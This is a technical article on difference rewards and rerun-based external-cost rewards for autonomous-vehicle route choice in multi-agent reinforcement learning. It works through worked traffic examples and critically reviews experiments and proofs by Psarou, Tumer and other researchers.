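If all agents receive difference rewards, total travel time is a potential function. When one agent switches routes, the total changes by exactly as much as the sum of that agent's own time and external cost. The exact toll had this effect for the ten commuters, and the identity extends the result to every network. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) gives the general rule, which lets the designer pick any baseline action for each agent.

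At the system optimum, no single switch can lower the total, so no agent can gain by switching and the optimum is an equilibrium. If agents move one at a time and only when they gain, each move also lowers the total. If all ten commuters start on the direct road, the first five to leave lower the total by 8.5, 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5 minutes. A sixth departure would raise it by 1.5 minutes, so the moves stop at the best split.

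On other networks, the moves can end before the drivers reach the best arrangement. Suppose two drivers, A and B, choose between roads P and Q. Each road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes per driver if both do. P starts beside A's home and Q beside B's, and reaching the farther road adds 15 minutes. Total travel time is lowest, at 20 minutes, when each driver takes the nearer road.

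Now suppose that each has settled on the farther road, so that both trips take 25 minutes and the total is 50. If A were selfish, it would switch to P, where its trip would take 20 minutes. This would delay B by 10 minutes, and B would then move to Q, after which both trips would take 10 minutes. With difference rewards, A weighs its saving of 5 minutes against the 10-minute delay to B and stays. B stays for the same reason. Difference rewards therefore keep them in an arrangement two and a half times as slow as the best one, which they could reach only by moving together.

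In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated how bad this can get when drivers pay marginal-cost tolls, which give them the same incentives. The optimum is always an equilibrium, but if travel times are linear in traffic, the total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be up to 3 times the optimum. The example of A and B approaches this ratio as the extra leg approaches 20 minutes. Without tolls, the limit is 2.5. If travel times can rise with the square of traffic, the limit is 13 with tolls and 9.58 without. Paccagnan and colleagues also designed tolls for linear travel times that reduce the worst case to about 2.01 and still use only information about each road.

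These limits are higher than the 4/3 that applies when each driver is a negligible share of traffic, because here a single driver can make up half the traffic on a road. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a result that marginal-cost tolls become optimal on a fixed network as the number of drivers grows. Learning may also keep agents out of the worst cases. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the equilibria behind the standard worst-case limits for congestion games are unstable under natural learning rules, so agents almost never settle there. But the bad arrangement of A and B is stable, because either driver would lose 5 minutes of reward by moving alone. Agents that come close to it therefore tend to stay.

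### Packets, departure times and routes

Wolpert and Tumer tested their reward on simulated data networks. Each router learned which outgoing link to use for each destination. It found the most similar traffic it had seen before and chose the link that had brought the best reward then. They compared this with shortest-path routing, in which each router knew the recent load on every other router and sent its packets down the path with the lowest cost for those packets. The table gives the average cost per packet before and after they added links that can cause Braess' paradox.

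| Network and load | Shortest path, before | Shortest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| Hex, 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly, 3, 2 and 1 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Ray, 4 and 4 | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |

Hex is the network of two highways and a link, with packets in place of travellers. At a load of 3, the new link raised the routing cost by about 10% under shortest-path routing and lowered it by about 3% under the difference-reward method. At a load of 4, the link also raised the cost slightly under the difference-reward method.

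The Hex result shows the benefit of counting the cost to all traffic, but it can't show that the subtraction in the difference reward helps. Wolpert and Tumer approximated an agent's effect set as all traffic bound for the same destination as the agent's, and removed that traffic. Hex has only one destination, so this removes all traffic and makes the reward equal to the system's score. The source is also the only router in Hex with a choice of links. The Butterfly and Ray networks are a better test because they have two destinations each, but neither experiment compared the difference reward with a team game.

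In all of these runs, the learner made only about half of the decisions. A program with full knowledge of the loads made the rest, choosing the link with the best difference reward. Without this help, the learner did about as well as shortest-path routing on Hex and worse on Ray. The traffic model was also simple. Sources sent the same load in every wave, and crossing a busy router raised a packet's cost but did not delay it.

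Tumer, Welch and Agogino did compare the difference reward with the system's score. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a single route, each with a learning agent that chose one of nine departure slots. Each slot could carry 250 drivers, and any excess stayed on the road into the next slot. In a harsher version, crowding also reduced the number who could leave the road. With 300 drivers in a slot, for instance, only 205 could leave. The system's score counted the traffic each slot carried and gave the most weight to the slot at the end of the working day.

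Tumer and colleagues report that agents with the difference reward reached 93–96% of the best possible score within the 400 simulated days, compared with 63–68% for agents that received the city's score and 48–72% for agents that received only the value of their own slot. Choosing slots at random achieved 62–64%, so the agents with the city's score had learned almost nothing, as one would expect when 999 other agents affect the same score. Those that received the value of their own slot improved for about 70 days and then got worse as more of them crowded into the popular slots.

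In another experiment, all 1,000 drivers wanted to arrive in the middle slot, and the system's score was the sum of their satisfaction with their arrival times. Under the harsher congestion, agents that pursued only their own driver's satisfaction reached 75–80% of the best total, while agents with an approximate difference reward reached about 90%, so the average driver was better off with the second kind of agent. In the milder version, selfish agents also came close to the optimum. Tumer and colleagues did not address whether drivers would follow their agents' advice.

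Drivers in that model choose their departure time rather than their route. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave 50 agents a choice of three paths through a small network with the same layout as Braess' example, so that paths shared some of their roads. They tested two ways of scoring a road. Agents given the difference reward reached the optimum with both, while agents rewarded with the system's score or their own path's score fell short. The main alternative was resource abstraction, which groups roads and penalises agents that overload a group. It matched the difference reward in one test, but only with a grouping chosen to suit the optimal solution, and the same grouping performed worst of all in the other test.

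Rădulescu and colleagues also explained why difference rewards had disappointing results in an earlier comparison. On a related problem of spreading agents over sections of a beach, difference rewards had levelled off at a score of about 8 out of a possible 11.04. The earlier formula for the day without the agent had reduced the crowding by one person but still counted the absent agent among the people enjoying the beach. With the correct formula, the difference reward was among the best methods tested.

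The scores in these experiments represent travel time poorly. On the beach, and on the roads in one of the two network tests, a section's score falls towards zero as more agents crowd onto it, so adding an agent to a badly crowded section does almost no further harm. The best arrangement on the beach puts 70 of the 100 agents on one section so that the other five stay uncrowded. If the score were total travel time, putting 70 drivers in one jam would make it much worse.

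Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan (2014), in *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice*, did use travel time. They compared a Q-learner rewarded for its own short trip with one that received a difference reward, and report that the difference reward lowered overall travel time. In the master's dissertation *Aprendizado por reforço multiagente*, from the same year, Grunitzki found the difference reward significantly better in one of two road scenarios. In the other, where more drivers were learning at once, the two rewards gave equivalent results. The user equilibrium there may already have been close to the optimum, as it was on the real road networks in the toll experiments, leaving little room for any reward to improve on it. Or so many simultaneous learners may have made even the difference reward too noisy. Grunitzki and de Oliveira Ramos (2020) returned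 to the choice of reward in *On the Role of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Traffic Assignment Problem*.

### Replaying the day or estimating it

When a formula gives the system's score, as in the beach problem, computing the difference reward takes one line of arithmetic. Without a formula, the designer has to work out what would have happened without the agent. Tumer and Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007 by running their simulator once more for each agent. This is accurate but slow, and many later methods train a neural network to estimate the comparison instead. The best-known, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could have taken and compares the prediction for the chosen action with the average. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applies the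 subtraction directly to the reward function, which avoids predicting the whole future. It trains a network to imitate the reward function only if that function is unknown.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares exact replay with a COMA-style estimate. In the simulation, eight agents representing ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the program replays one time step without that agent's firefighting but with the same random events. If it drew new random events, the reward could credit the agent for a chance change in the fire.

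Damage was measured by how long each part of the map burned, as a share of a fixed maximum. It was 26.6% when all agents received the same team reward and 20.9% when they received difference rewards from the replay. The learned estimate did no better than the team reward. Its networks predicted the team's results well, with an R² of about 0.9, but when Moghaddasi replayed the rest of the fire to check the credit assigned to individual actions, it was 9 to 42 times too large.

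The same could happen in traffic. If 1,000 drivers take 20 minutes each, a model that predicts their total travel time to within 1% can still be wrong by 200 minutes, far more than most single vehicles add. The errors in the predictions with and without the vehicle may partly cancel, but an accurate total doesn't guarantee that they will.

Researchers also use this comparison to train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each model by how much the team's result changes when that model is absent and the others stay fixed. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a problem with a similar reward. Removing one model's contribution left the model that wrote the final report with incomplete material unlike what it had been trained on, so the change in quality depended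 partly on how well that model could compensate. In a routing simulation, the designer can prevent such reactions by keeping every other vehicle's route and departure time the same.

The remaining obstacle is computing time, because the day must be rerun once for each vehicle, without that vehicle. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds external cost to the rewards of simulated autonomous vehicles (AVs). *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) examines whether a designer can reduce the number of reruns by adding external cost only to the rewards of the AVs that affect others most.

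## Building the reward in a traffic simulator

Anastasia Psarou and colleagues at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków measure a vehicle's external cost by rerunning a simulated day without it. They introduced the method in October 2025, in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and used it again in October 2026, in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. Both papers use much the same simulator and reruns, but they use different formulas to turn delays into a reward, and a social weight of 1 means something quite different in each.

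### The simulated city

The streets, the drivers and their daily routine come from RouteRL, which Akman and colleagues built around the traffic simulator SUMO. SUMO has rules for how each vehicle follows the car ahead, changes lanes and crosses junctions, so delay comes from encounters between vehicles, such as one car waiting for another at a yield sign, rather than from a formula for each road. RouteRL takes its maps from OpenStreetMap, and a program called JanuX gives each driver a short list of possible routes. The lists, the departure times and the number of vehicles stay the same from day to day.

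An experiment starts with only human drivers. After every trip, each simulated human updates an estimate of how good each route is. Their choices eventually settle, though Akman and colleagues note that this need not be at a user equilibrium. Psarou and colleagues allowed 200 days for this in their 2025 toy network and 300 days in their 2026 experiments. AVs then replace some of the humans. Each AV takes over its driver's origin, destination, departure time and list of routes, and starts learning which route to take. The remaining humans stop learning. In the 2026 experiments, they draw a route each day from the probabilities they had reached by day 300.

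The AVs accelerate, brake and judge gaps in traffic exactly as the human-driven vehicles do, so any change in traffic after the switch must come from route choice rather than better driving.

Freezing the humans gives the AVs a steadier environment to learn in, but it also stops the humans from reacting to the AVs. In a real city, if AVs leave a busy road, other drivers may notice that it has become faster and fill it again. The simulations leave this out, so they may overstate how long the benefit of a considerate AV would last. RouteRL can also let humans keep adapting.

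RouteRL already offered a "social" reward before Psarou and colleagues added theirs. COeXISTENCE's *Medium-Sized Network*, a tutorial from the project that produced the software, defines it as half the agent's own travel time plus half the average travel time of all agents. Each agent has only a small effect on the average, so with N agents, a minute of delay to somebody else counts only 1/(N + 1) as much as a minute of the agent's own time. For the ten commuters that is 1/11, which would be enough to make only one of them leave the direct road. With 1,000 vehicles, it is about a thousandth. The average is also as noisy as a team reward.

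### Removing one vehicle and replaying the day

For each day of training, the program of Psarou and colleagues does the following.

1. It goes through the vehicles in order of departure. Each human draws a route and each AV chooses one. SUMO simulates the traffic, and the program records every vehicle's travel time.
2. It removes one AV and simulates the day again. All other vehicles leave at the same time and take the same route as before.
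3. For each of these vehicles, it subtracts the travel time in the rerun from the travel time in the original run. The result is the delay that the missing AV caused.
4. It writes the delays into one column of a table, the marginal cost matrix. Each column belongs to an AV that the program removed and each row to a vehicle that the AV may have delayed. The sum of the column is the AV's external cost.
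5. It restores the AV and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next one.
6. It calculates the rewards, and each AV updates its policy.

The 2025 paper includes a sample of the matrix from a toy network with two routes. The shorter route has a yield sign where it meets the longer one. AVs 1, 3 and 5 set off in that order, two time steps apart, with AV 3 on the shorter route and the other two on the longer one.

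| Delay in seconds | Caused by AV 1 | Caused by AV 3 | Caused by AV 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To AV 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| To AV 3 | 21 | – | 9.6 |
| To AV 5 | 0 | 1.2 | – |

AV 5 delayed AV 3 by 9.6 seconds, even though AV 5 set off later, because AV 3 had to wait for it at the yield sign. A method that traces delay back through a queue, like the one in MATSim, charges only the cars in front and has no obvious way to charge AV 5. The rerun needs no rule about who can delay whom. The same entry shows why learning is hard in this network. AV 3 chooses its route before AV 5 does, so it can't observe AV 5's route, which will affect its travel time.

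The original matrix shows delays as negative numbers, so adding them to the reward lowers it. The formula printed with the matrix has the opposite sign if its symbols mean travel times, as the text says. Programming the formula that way would reward AVs for delaying others.

The rerun keeps every other vehicle on its original route, but some AVs may have chosen their routes because of the removed vehicle. In 2025 each AV could see which routes earlier vehicles had taken, and in 2026 it saw an estimate of each route's travel time based on earlier vehicles making the same trip. Suppose an early AV takes the direct road, and a later one sees this and takes the bypass. The rerun removes the first AV but leaves the second on the bypass, so the first AV's external cost leaves out the time the second lost by switching. The comparison day still contains an effect of the first AV's choice, and the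 proof of alignment fails when this happens. The humans don't react to the day's traffic, so only AVs that can observe earlier departures cause this problem.

Chance is another possible source of error. SUMO can add random variation to traffic, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. In 2025, Psarou and colleagues used the same seed for the original day and the reruns. According to SUMO's documentation on *Randomness*, the same inputs and seed should produce the same day, but a rerun has one vehicle fewer, and many vehicles draw their random numbers from a shared sequence. In a 2025 thread on the sumo-user mailing list, *Question regarding the influence of the ccoolness-Parameter on SUMO*, a user changed one setting of one car and found that cars it could not have affected moved differently. A reply suggested that the car had used more of the shared random numbers,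 so the others received different ones.

That case used a different driving model from RouteRL's. But SUMO also gives each vehicle a slightly different preferred speed by default, drawn at random when the vehicle is created. Removing one car might therefore change the speeds of cars that enter later, and the effect would look like delay caused by the missing car. The exact zeros in the sample matrix suggest that this did not happen in the toy network. On larger networks, averaging over several seeds would reduce such errors but would require more reruns.

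### Counting seconds or counting vehicles

The 2026 formula uses the delays as they are:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (sum of the delays to all other vehicles)

At a social weight β of 1, this is exactly the difference reward. The 2025 formula first passes each delay, in seconds, through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (sum of tanh(delay) over the other vehicles)

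The tanh function maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A delay of 0.1 seconds remains about 0.1, 1 second becomes 0.76, and 3 seconds becomes 0.995, so 3 seconds and 300 seconds both count as about 1. The sum is therefore roughly the number of vehicles the AV delays minus the number it speeds up. Among the three AVs in the sample, AV 1 caused 17.5 times as much delay as AV 3, but its penalty was only 1.2 times as large.

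Psarou and colleagues chose tanh to limit the influence of extreme values while keeping the direction of each effect. With it, each vehicle can contribute at most β to the penalty. A single blocked junction can delay one vehicle by many minutes, and without this limit, a learner that moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward each new reward would need many normal days to recover from the resulting penalty.

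The disadvantage of the tanh version is that the identity from the previous section no longer holds. A commuter on the direct road with nine others adds 600 seconds of their own travel time and 60 seconds of delay for each of the others, or 1,140 seconds in total. At a weight of 1, the tanh version counts each of those delays as 1 and gives 600 + 9 = 609. This is less than the 630 seconds the bypass takes, so all ten commuters stay on the direct road, as selfish drivers would.

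A higher weight can make up for the compression in this example. With n drivers on the direct road, the cost of driving there is 60n + β(n − 1) seconds.

| Social weight β with tanh | Drivers on the direct road | Total minutes for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 60 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 200 | 3 | 82.5 |

At a weight of 60, each delayed driver counts for the true delay of 60 seconds, and the commuters split optimally between the two roads. At 200, the weight that Psarou and colleagues used in most of their toy-network experiments, the third driver on the direct road has a cost of 580 seconds and a fourth would have a cost of 840. The fourth driver takes the bypass, even though taking the direct road would shorten the total travel time. The total is still lower than with selfish driving, but 5 minutes above the optimum.

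The weight of 60 works only because every delay in the example is the same length. Suppose an AV has two routes that are equally fast for itself. The first delays one vehicle by 100 seconds, and the second delays ten vehicles by 3 seconds each, so the second adds 70 seconds less to total travel time. But with tanh the penalties are about 1 and 10 times the weight, so the AV prefers the first route at any positive weight β, and the reward is not aligned in this case.

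A good value of β for the 2025 formula can't be carried over to the 2026 one, because β has different units in each. In the 2025 formula, β is a number of seconds per delayed vehicle. At a β of 200, delaying one vehicle counts as 200 seconds, more than three times as long as a typical trip in the toy network, which takes about a minute. For the street network of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 vehicles, Psarou and colleagues used a β of 0.3. An AV that delayed all 110 others would receive a penalty of at most 33 seconds, however long the delays were. In the 2026 formula, β compares seconds with seconds, so at 0.3, ten seconds of delay to others would count as much as three seconds of the AV's own.

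The short version of the first paper, which Psarou and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, still has the tanh. The October 2026 paper describes its marginal cost as following the earlier formulation, but its formula sums the differences in travel time without the tanh.

### Whose delay counts

A column of the matrix can include only the other AVs or every vehicle on the road. The 2025 paper tried both, under the names "AV group marginal" and "system marginal", while the 2026 paper includes every vehicle. Including human drivers requires no extra reruns, because each rerun already produces a travel time for every remaining vehicle.

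The choice can make a large difference. Suppose five of the ten commuters are AVs and the other five are humans who always take the direct road. The AVs use plain minutes and a social weight of 1.

| What the AVs' reward includes | AVs on the direct road | Total minutes, AVs | Total minutes, humans | Total minutes, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Own time and delay to other AVs | 3 | 45 | 40 | 85 |
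| Own time and delay to everyone | 0 | 52.5 | 25 | 77.5 |

If the AVs count only delay to one another, two of them move to the bypass, which is best for the five AVs as a group. The humans also gain, as a side effect. If the AVs count delay to everyone, all five take the bypass and total travel time is as low as possible, but the AVs spend more time on the road than if they were all selfish. A company that owned all five AVs would therefore prefer that they count only delay to one another, while a city would prefer that they count delay to everyone.

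Psarou and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two in the toy network. They designed that network so that the same route is best for each driver and for the whole system, so it can't distinguish the two well.

### Why the added term is "intrinsic"

Psarou and colleagues (2025) call the external cost in their reward an intrinsic reward. The phrase comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, as in play, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for an outcome such as food or money. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to learning programs. They placed an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent received an intrinsic reward whenever the light or sound changed in a way it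 had not predicted. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the agent turned to something else. It first learned simple skills, such as switching on the light, and then combined them to make the monkey cry out, which took 14 actions in sequence.

External cost has little in common with this kind of curiosity, because it doesn't fade as the agent learns and it concerns what happens to others. Researchers have never agreed on the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, called the subject "murky and controversial". In the work on routing, "intrinsic" means only that the designer has added external cost to the travel time the agent would otherwise minimise.

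The more direct source is Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward has the form αe + βc, where e is the ordinary reward from the environment and c measures how much the agent's action changes what other agents do. To find c, the program calculates how another agent would have responded to each action the first agent could have taken instead. If the other agent would go left half the time on average, but goes left 90% of the time after the first agent's actual action, the influence is strong and the bonus is high. In two simulated apple-gathering games, agents with this bonus obtained more reward as a group than agents without it. In one case, an agent learned to move only when there were apples to collect, and others used its movements as a signal.

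Psarou and colleagues kept the weighted sum and the counterfactual comparison from Jaques and colleagues' social influence reward, but changed the second term to measure external cost. The social influence term rewards an agent for influencing others whether it helps or harms them, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence another in an uncooperative way. An AV could earn such a bonus by blocking a junction and forcing other vehicles to change their plans. The external cost term penalises that behaviour if it slows anyone down. But calculating it requires the travel times of all the other vehicles, whereas Jaques and colleagues wanted a reward that an agent could work out just by watching others.

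Other traffic research rewards a vehicle for keeping control over its own future. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (Papala, Polani and Tiomkin, 2025) simulates cars on a single-lane loop, where jams form because drivers brake at random. It replaces some of the cars with ones that choose their speed to maximise "empowerment", a measure of how strongly a car's next few actions can affect the situation it ends up in. A car stuck behind a slow one has less empowerment than a car with open road ahead, because it will soon have to brake whatever it does. The calculation uses only the distance to the car in front and that car's speed, and includes neither travel time nor delay to others.

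Traffic flow nevertheless rose by up to about 27% when ordinary cars braked at random with a probability of 0.2 per time step, and by up to about 58% when that probability was 0.5. These are the best results over a range of traffic densities, with up to 70% of the cars using the new rule. On nearly empty roads, flow fell slightly. Part of the gain probably comes from exempting the empowered cars from random braking, which sometimes keeps ordinary cars in this model from starting to move at the front of a jam. Comparing the empowered cars with ordinary cars that don't brake at random would show how much empowerment itself contributes.

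On a single-lane road, a car that keeps its options open also leaves room for traffic to flow, so its interests largely match everyone else's. When drivers choose routes, a driver's interests can conflict with those of others, as they do for the ten commuters.

### Millions of extra days

Each AV needs one extra simulation for each day of training. In the toy network, ten AVs choose between two routes, giving 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. If traffic is otherwise identical every day, a program could store the matrix for each combination and need at most 10,240 reruns, ten for each combination. With random traffic, the same combination can produce different delays, so stored results are less useful.

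On a real street network, the same combination will almost never occur twice. Training requires the matrix only for the days that occur, which comes to 3,000 reruns for the ten AVs that learned for 300 days in Saint-Arnoult. Psarou and colleagues warned in 2025 that computing time would grow exponentially with the number of possible combinations, but this applies only if one wants the matrix for all of them.

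The number of reruns still becomes very large for a city. In 2026, Psarou and colleagues gave the example of 400 AVs that train for 10,000 days, which takes four million reruns. If each took ten seconds, one processor would need about 15 months. The reruns for a given day don't depend on one another, so a hundred processors could finish in about five days. But total computing time rises faster than the number of AVs if the city's traffic grows with it, because there are more reruns and each simulates more vehicles.

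The method needs only one rerun per AV, however many routes the AV could have taken, because it compares the day with the AV against a single day without it. With four routes to choose from, replaying every alternative would take three reruns per AV. Only training requires these reruns, since an AV that has learned its policy can choose a route without knowing its external cost.

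## Whether the added term changes the outcome or only speeds up learning

Adding external cost to the reward can lead AVs to routes that selfish AVs would not settle on, as a toll does for the ten commuters. It can also help them find the routes they would want anyway more quickly. Psarou and colleagues first tested their reward on a small network where selfish AVs had done surprisingly badly. The best route for each driver there was also the best for everyone, so the reward could only speed up learning.

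### Ten learners and a yield sign

The small network is the two-route network from the previous section, with 22 vehicles a day. Route 0 is shorter but has the yield sign, and Route 1 has priority. The simulated humans settle on Route 0, where nobody has to yield because Route 1 is empty. Ten of them then switch to AVs, while the other twelve keep taking Route 0. If all the AVs also take Route 0, total travel time is minimal and no AV can save time by changing routes.

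In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) trained selfish AVs on this network with standard algorithms. Only two, IPPO and MAPPO, got the AVs to settle on Route 0, and learning took thousands of simulated days. These problems appeared with as few as three to five AVs. In *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Psarou (2026) reports that when departure times varied, the AVs did not find the best routes even after extensive training. In *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues also report frequent failures on complex networks.

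The task is harder than a choice between two routes suggests, because early in training the AVs try both routes, and those on Route 1 delay everyone on Route 0. The sample matrix in the previous section comes from a day when five of the ten AVs were on Route 1. AV 1 alone added 21 seconds to AV 3's trip on Route 0, on a network where a typical trip takes about a minute. From such days AV 3 learns that Route 0 is slow. If it then moves to Route 1, it makes Route 0 slower for the AVs still trying it. The other AVs hardly affect its own trip on Route 1, so its reward doesn't reflect the delay it causes.

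Researchers call this mistake relative over-generalization, in which an agent judges an action by how well it works with partners who are still exploring. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two agents that each choose A, B or C and share one reward. They get 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. While both choose at random, A earns an average of −3, and B and C each earn −2. A has the higher average reward only if the partner chooses it more than 40% of the time, so both agents learn to avoid it, even though they would earn the most by choosing it together. Route 0 on the yield network corresponds to A.

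### Faster learning with external cost

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, repeated the experiment with external cost in the reward. They used three learning algorithms:

- UCB (upper confidence bound) keeps an average reward for each route and adds a bonus to routes it has seldom tried.
- IDQN (independent deep Q-learning) gives each AV a neural network that predicts the reward of each route from the traffic the AV observes.
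- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) changes each AV's policy in small steps and lets the AVs pool information during training, though each later chooses alone.

The social weight β was 200, so an AV that made several drivers wait at the yield sign got a heavy penalty that same day, even if its own trip was quick.

The table shows average travel times in seconds over the last 100 days, when the AVs had stopped exploring. Traffic was deterministic, so the same routes always led to the same travel times. The AVs' reward counted delay to every vehicle.

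| Algorithm | AVs, selfish | AVs, with external cost | Humans, selfish | Humans, with external cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

With UCB, total travel time for the 22 vehicles fell by 17%. The humans gained most because they were the ones waiting at the yield sign. The paper's text reports a fall "from over 70s (IDQN)" to 57 seconds for AVs, but its table gives 70.3 seconds as the humans' time and 64.1 as the selfish AVs' time. The benefit was similar when SUMO's random seed varied from day to day, with UCB reducing the AVs' average from 62.9 to 57.0 seconds and the humans' from 61.5 to 50.9. This test was milder than the one with varying departure times, in which selfish AVs had failed.

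Adding external cost to the reward made MAPPO learn much faster but hardly changed the travel times it reached. In the earlier experiment, selfish MAPPO eventually brought the AVs to 57.4 seconds and the humans to 51.2, almost exactly the times in the table for MAPPO with external cost. Psarou and colleagues write that the baseline algorithms fail to reach the optimum, but for MAPPO this is true only within the few hundred days they allowed.

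It is less clear how much computation this saves. With the reruns, training ten AVs for 300 days takes 3,300 simulations, unless the program can reuse earlier results. Selfish AVs need no reruns, so training them for several thousand days may take about as much computation.

The speed also depends on the weight β. With UCB, the AVs reached Route 0 after about 300 days at a weight of 10, and sooner at 100 or 200. With MAPPO, raising the weight from 10 to 100 made no noticeable difference. With IDQN, every weight tested except 0.3 worked, after about 400 days. The failure at 0.3 is unsurprising, since delaying another vehicle then reduces an AV's reward by at most 0.3 seconds.

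Part of the speed-up with UCB may come from the larger scale of the rewards rather than from accounting for other drivers. In its standard form, UCB's bonus for seldom-tried routes doesn't grow with the rewards, so if rewards differ by hundreds of seconds instead of a few, the bonus matters less and the AVs stop exploring sooner. This puts fewer AVs on Route 1 and makes Route 0 easier to evaluate. Multiplying the selfish reward by a constant would be a simple way to isolate this effect.

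### Checking every combination of routes

If the new reward had given the AVs an easier game with a different solution, faster learning would be less impressive, and critics could dismiss the result as "optimizing a different problem". To rule this out, Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' routes for equilibria, where no AV could get a higher reward by switching routes alone.

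With selfish rewards, the only equilibrium had all ten AVs on Route 0. It remained the only equilibrium at every reported positive weight on the added term, from 0.3 to 100. At negative weights, which reward AVs for delaying others, there could be several equilibria.

This is good evidence for the yield network, with two limits. First, the main experiments used a weight of 200, which is outside the reported range. If leaving Route 0 added 15 seconds to an AV's travel time and lowered its tanh total by 0.1, leaving would reduce the AV's reward by 5 seconds at a weight of 100 but increase it by 5 seconds at a weight of 200. Such a reversal probably didn't happen, because AVs trained at 200 did settle on Route 0.

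The other limit is that the twelve humans never leave Route 0. Psarou and colleagues found two equilibria when all 22 drivers can choose. In one, everybody takes Route 0. The other probably has everybody on Route 1, since a lone driver on Route 0 would have to yield to all the rest.

When a game has two equilibria, agents' concern for others can affect which one they reach, even if both remain equilibria. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied this in a game where two players each either hunt a stag or forage. In one version, hunting together pays each player 2 and foraging always pays 1. If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish player does better by hunting only when the partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. For a player who values both payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because that player also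 counts the partner's loss from hunting alone. Learners are then more likely to end up hunting together.

In simulations, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making one of two players care about the other worked almost as well as making both care. With five players the results were mixed. In a game where everyone's success depended on the player who worked least, even several players who cared about the others might not help.

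### The argument that the equilibria never change

Psarou and colleagues also offer a general proof, which they say "can easily be extended to bigger networks". In outline, it has four steps:

1. The program finds an AV's external cost by comparing the actual day with a day without that AV. The day without the AV is the same whichever route the AV took.
2. When the AV switches routes, its cost therefore changes by the change in its own travel time plus β times the change in everyone else's.
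3. Both changes have the same sign. A switch that shortens the AV's own trip doesn't lengthen the others' trips in total, and a switch that lengthens it doesn't shorten theirs.
4. The AV therefore ranks its routes in the same order at every β from zero upwards, so the equilibria stay the same.

Step 1 is true by construction. Step 2 follows from it if the reward uses the delay in seconds, but not if it uses the tanh of the delay. Suppose an AV delays another vehicle by 3 seconds on one route and 13 on the other. The tanh of the delay is about 1 in both cases, so the reward hardly changes when the AV switches routes. But the proof applies tanh to the 10-second difference and gets a change of about 1. With several vehicles, the total change in the reward can even have the opposite sign from the total in the proof.

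The conclusion depends on step 3, which is an assumption that Psarou and colleagues call "aligned externality". They also argue that the added term contributes only a constant that doesn't depend on the AV's route. This is true only of the others' travel times on the day without the AV. The reward also includes their travel times on the actual day, which do depend on the AV's route.

As the section on difference rewards showed, Step 1 would be enough if every AV already received the system's score as its reward. But Psarou and colleagues start from selfish rewards, which don't include the other drivers' travel times.

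### Two examples where the assumption fails

For the ten commuters, step 3 fails at every split with at least two drivers on the direct road. When all ten are on it, a driver who switches to the bypass loses half a minute but saves the others nine minutes in total. When β is 1, the equilibrium therefore moves from ten drivers on the direct road to five, as it does with a toll.

Psarou and colleagues also give a weaker version of the proof for cases where the signs differ, but it covers only a limited range of weights. For the ten commuters, that range ends at 0.5/9, or about 0.056. At any higher weight, the tenth driver prefers the bypass, so the selfish equilibrium no longer exists. If step 3 were true in every case, no selfish switch could add to the others' total delay, and there would be no reason to charge tolls.

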